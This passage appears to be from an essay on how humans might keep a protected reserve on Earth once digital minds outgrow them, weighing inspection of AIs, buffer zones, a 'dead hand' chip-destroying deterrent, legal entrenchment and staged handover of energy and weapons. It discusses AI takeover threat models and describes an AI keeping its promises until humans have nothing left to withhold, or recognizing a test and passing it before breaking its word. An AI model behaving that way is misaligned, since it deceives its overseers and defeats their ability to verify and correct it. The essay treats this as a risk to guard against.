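The other powers would have to break up the fast-growing one well before then, and each would prefer to leave the burden and danger to the rest. The fast-growing power could also gain control of some of the others, as Milošević did with half the votes in Yugoslavia's presidency.

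Rivalry can be dangerous for a small territory, as Fazal found for buffer states. Earth would be safest if each power mainly wanted to keep the others from having it and could see that they were staying away.

### Inspection, distance and weapons

Salib and Goldstein would make AIs easier to monitor by requiring them to report to regulators, record how they use computing power and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights, partly because wars often begin when two sides misjudge each other's strength. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

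Inspection works best when the inspector can respond to what it finds. Austria kept its dispute with Italy open until Italy had carried out the last measure it had promised for South Tyrol, while the UN did not even leave observers in Eritrea. Residents of a human reserve might not understand what they were inspecting, so they would need AI inspectors and would have to decide whether to trust them.

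A buffer zone, an empty region where nobody may build industry or station weapons, would be easier to watch. India keeps boats away from North Sentinel with such a zone. In space, the main benefit would be warning time. A zone extending 15 million kilometres from Earth, a tenth of the distance to the Sun, would give about 42 hours' warning of a craft travelling at 100 kilometres a second, and about four hours' warning of one travelling at 1,000 kilometres a second. The zone would not stop collectors closer to the Sun from shading the planet, so the terms would also have to protect the path of sunlight to Earth.

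Altman's research suggests that a buffer would also be seized first, since modern conquerors prefer thinly populated places without garrisons. Losing it would still give the reserve's residents a clear warning, but that would help only if they could act on it.

Salib and Goldstein consider how humans could defend themselves. A system for shutting down hostile AIs would not have to be perfect, because even a moderate chance of success would make an attack risky. They also consider a "dead hand", a device that would wreck advanced chip production if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs more than humans, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. The Basotho fought to keep their guns and escaped Cape rule, whereas the Sioux were losing their weapons when Congress took the Black Hills.

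The smaller the share of total resources humans hold, the less harm they would need to threaten to protect it. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from war, so both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 40%. A reserve would hold far less than that, so a much smaller threat could protect it. If a digital civilization already used all the sunlight that misses Earth, taking the planet would add about half a billionth to its supply. If it valued energy in proportion to quantity, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would outweigh that gain.

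This calculation favours humans only late in the process. While the machines are still on Earth, the reserve might contain half of everything within their reach, and humans would need a far greater deterrent. The calculation also leaves out the guarantor's fear of a weapon that could hurt it. That fear gives it a reason to disarm the residents, and a fast enough attacker might do so before they could respond. A dead hand would also become a weaker deterrent once most chips came from factories in space.

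### Entrenchment and income

In the historical cases, governments got around entrenched promises in several ways, and careful drafting could prevent some of them. The residents should have their own veto, which India's princes lacked. The veto should rank above the guarantor's ordinary laws, unlike the three-quarters rule in the Fort Laramie treaty. The residents should choose, without outside approval, the body that exercises the veto, and if that body cannot meet, the law should treat consent as refused. This rule would have made it harder for India to act in place of Kashmir's missing assembly.

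The law could also require the residents to approve any surrender of territory twice, ten years apart, so that they could recover from a moment of panic or clever persuasion. But the delay might make the rule a target, because ten years would feel like ten thousand to minds that think a thousand times faster than people.

No legal wording can protect a reserve from a guarantor that stops obeying its own law. Kosovo's assembly had a veto when the tanks arrived, but the veto did not protect it. Entrenchment is most useful against a power that still wants to see itself as lawful.

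A reserve should have its own revenue and produce its own food and electricity, even if imports would be cheaper, because dependence would make it easier to coerce. Congress obtained its agreement on the Black Hills by threatening to cut off food to the Sioux. Moravec's residents would be more exposed, since they would live on taxes from companies that could move elsewhere. But financial independence only makes coercion harder, and Hong Kong's did not save its autonomy.

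Residents who owned property outside the reserve would not lose everything if the territory fell. Moravec mentions that in the early 1980s James Albus, who headed automation research at the U.S. National Bureau of Standards, proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Humans could hold similar stock in industry beyond Earth. Their dividends would depend on the same company law that protected digital shareholders, so Hanson's argument is strongest for this kind of property.

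Allowing residents to sell their stock would be a risk, as it was for the owners of allotted land on American reservations. A trust could pay residents the income and forbid them to sell the stock. But if that restriction applied only to humans, their stock would again be a special kind of property, which a majority could cancel without endangering its own property.

### What cannot wait

Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights can prevent a war only during a limited period. People can control weak AIs without granting them rights, and an extremely powerful AI would have nothing to fear or gain from humans. Rights matter in between, when an AI is dangerous but would still lose something in a war. People are unlikely to recognize reliably when that period begins, so Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late.

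The main risk of granting AIs rights early is that the rights might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein expect people to agree quickly to withdraw them if AIs made a serious attempt to seize power. That reassures humans, but it makes the promise less valuable to AIs, because an AI that had done nothing wrong could lose its rights over what another AI had done.

For a human reserve to last, people would first have to get the motives of digital minds right, before those minds began designing their own successors. Limits on copying and on the size of any one digital power must also be set early, because the parties they restrict would soon be strong enough to refuse them. Inspection methods need to be tested while human experts can still catch an inspector's mistakes.

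Claims on resources in space are easiest to settle before anyone depends on them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but governments still disagree about who owns what miners extract. If an asteroid belt were divided before anyone used it, nobody would have to give up a working mine. Tax rates, membership rules and the width of a buffer zone could be settled later, provided the residents kept the power to propose changes.

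Humans could also transfer control of energy, industry and weapons in stages, on the model of South Tyrol, beginning each stage only after the digital side had carried out its part of the previous one. The weakness of this plan is that humans would have nothing left to withhold after the final stage. A digital power that intended to break its word could keep it until then, so a good record during the handover would be limited evidence of what it would do afterwards.

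From that point, the reserve would depend mostly on safeguards that work without human pressure, such as the motives of digital minds or rivals willing to restrain one another. People could test these safeguards beforehand by letting digital courts and police settle a real dispute between humans and a powerful AI company while humans could still overrule the result. An AI that recognized the test could still pass it and break the promise later.
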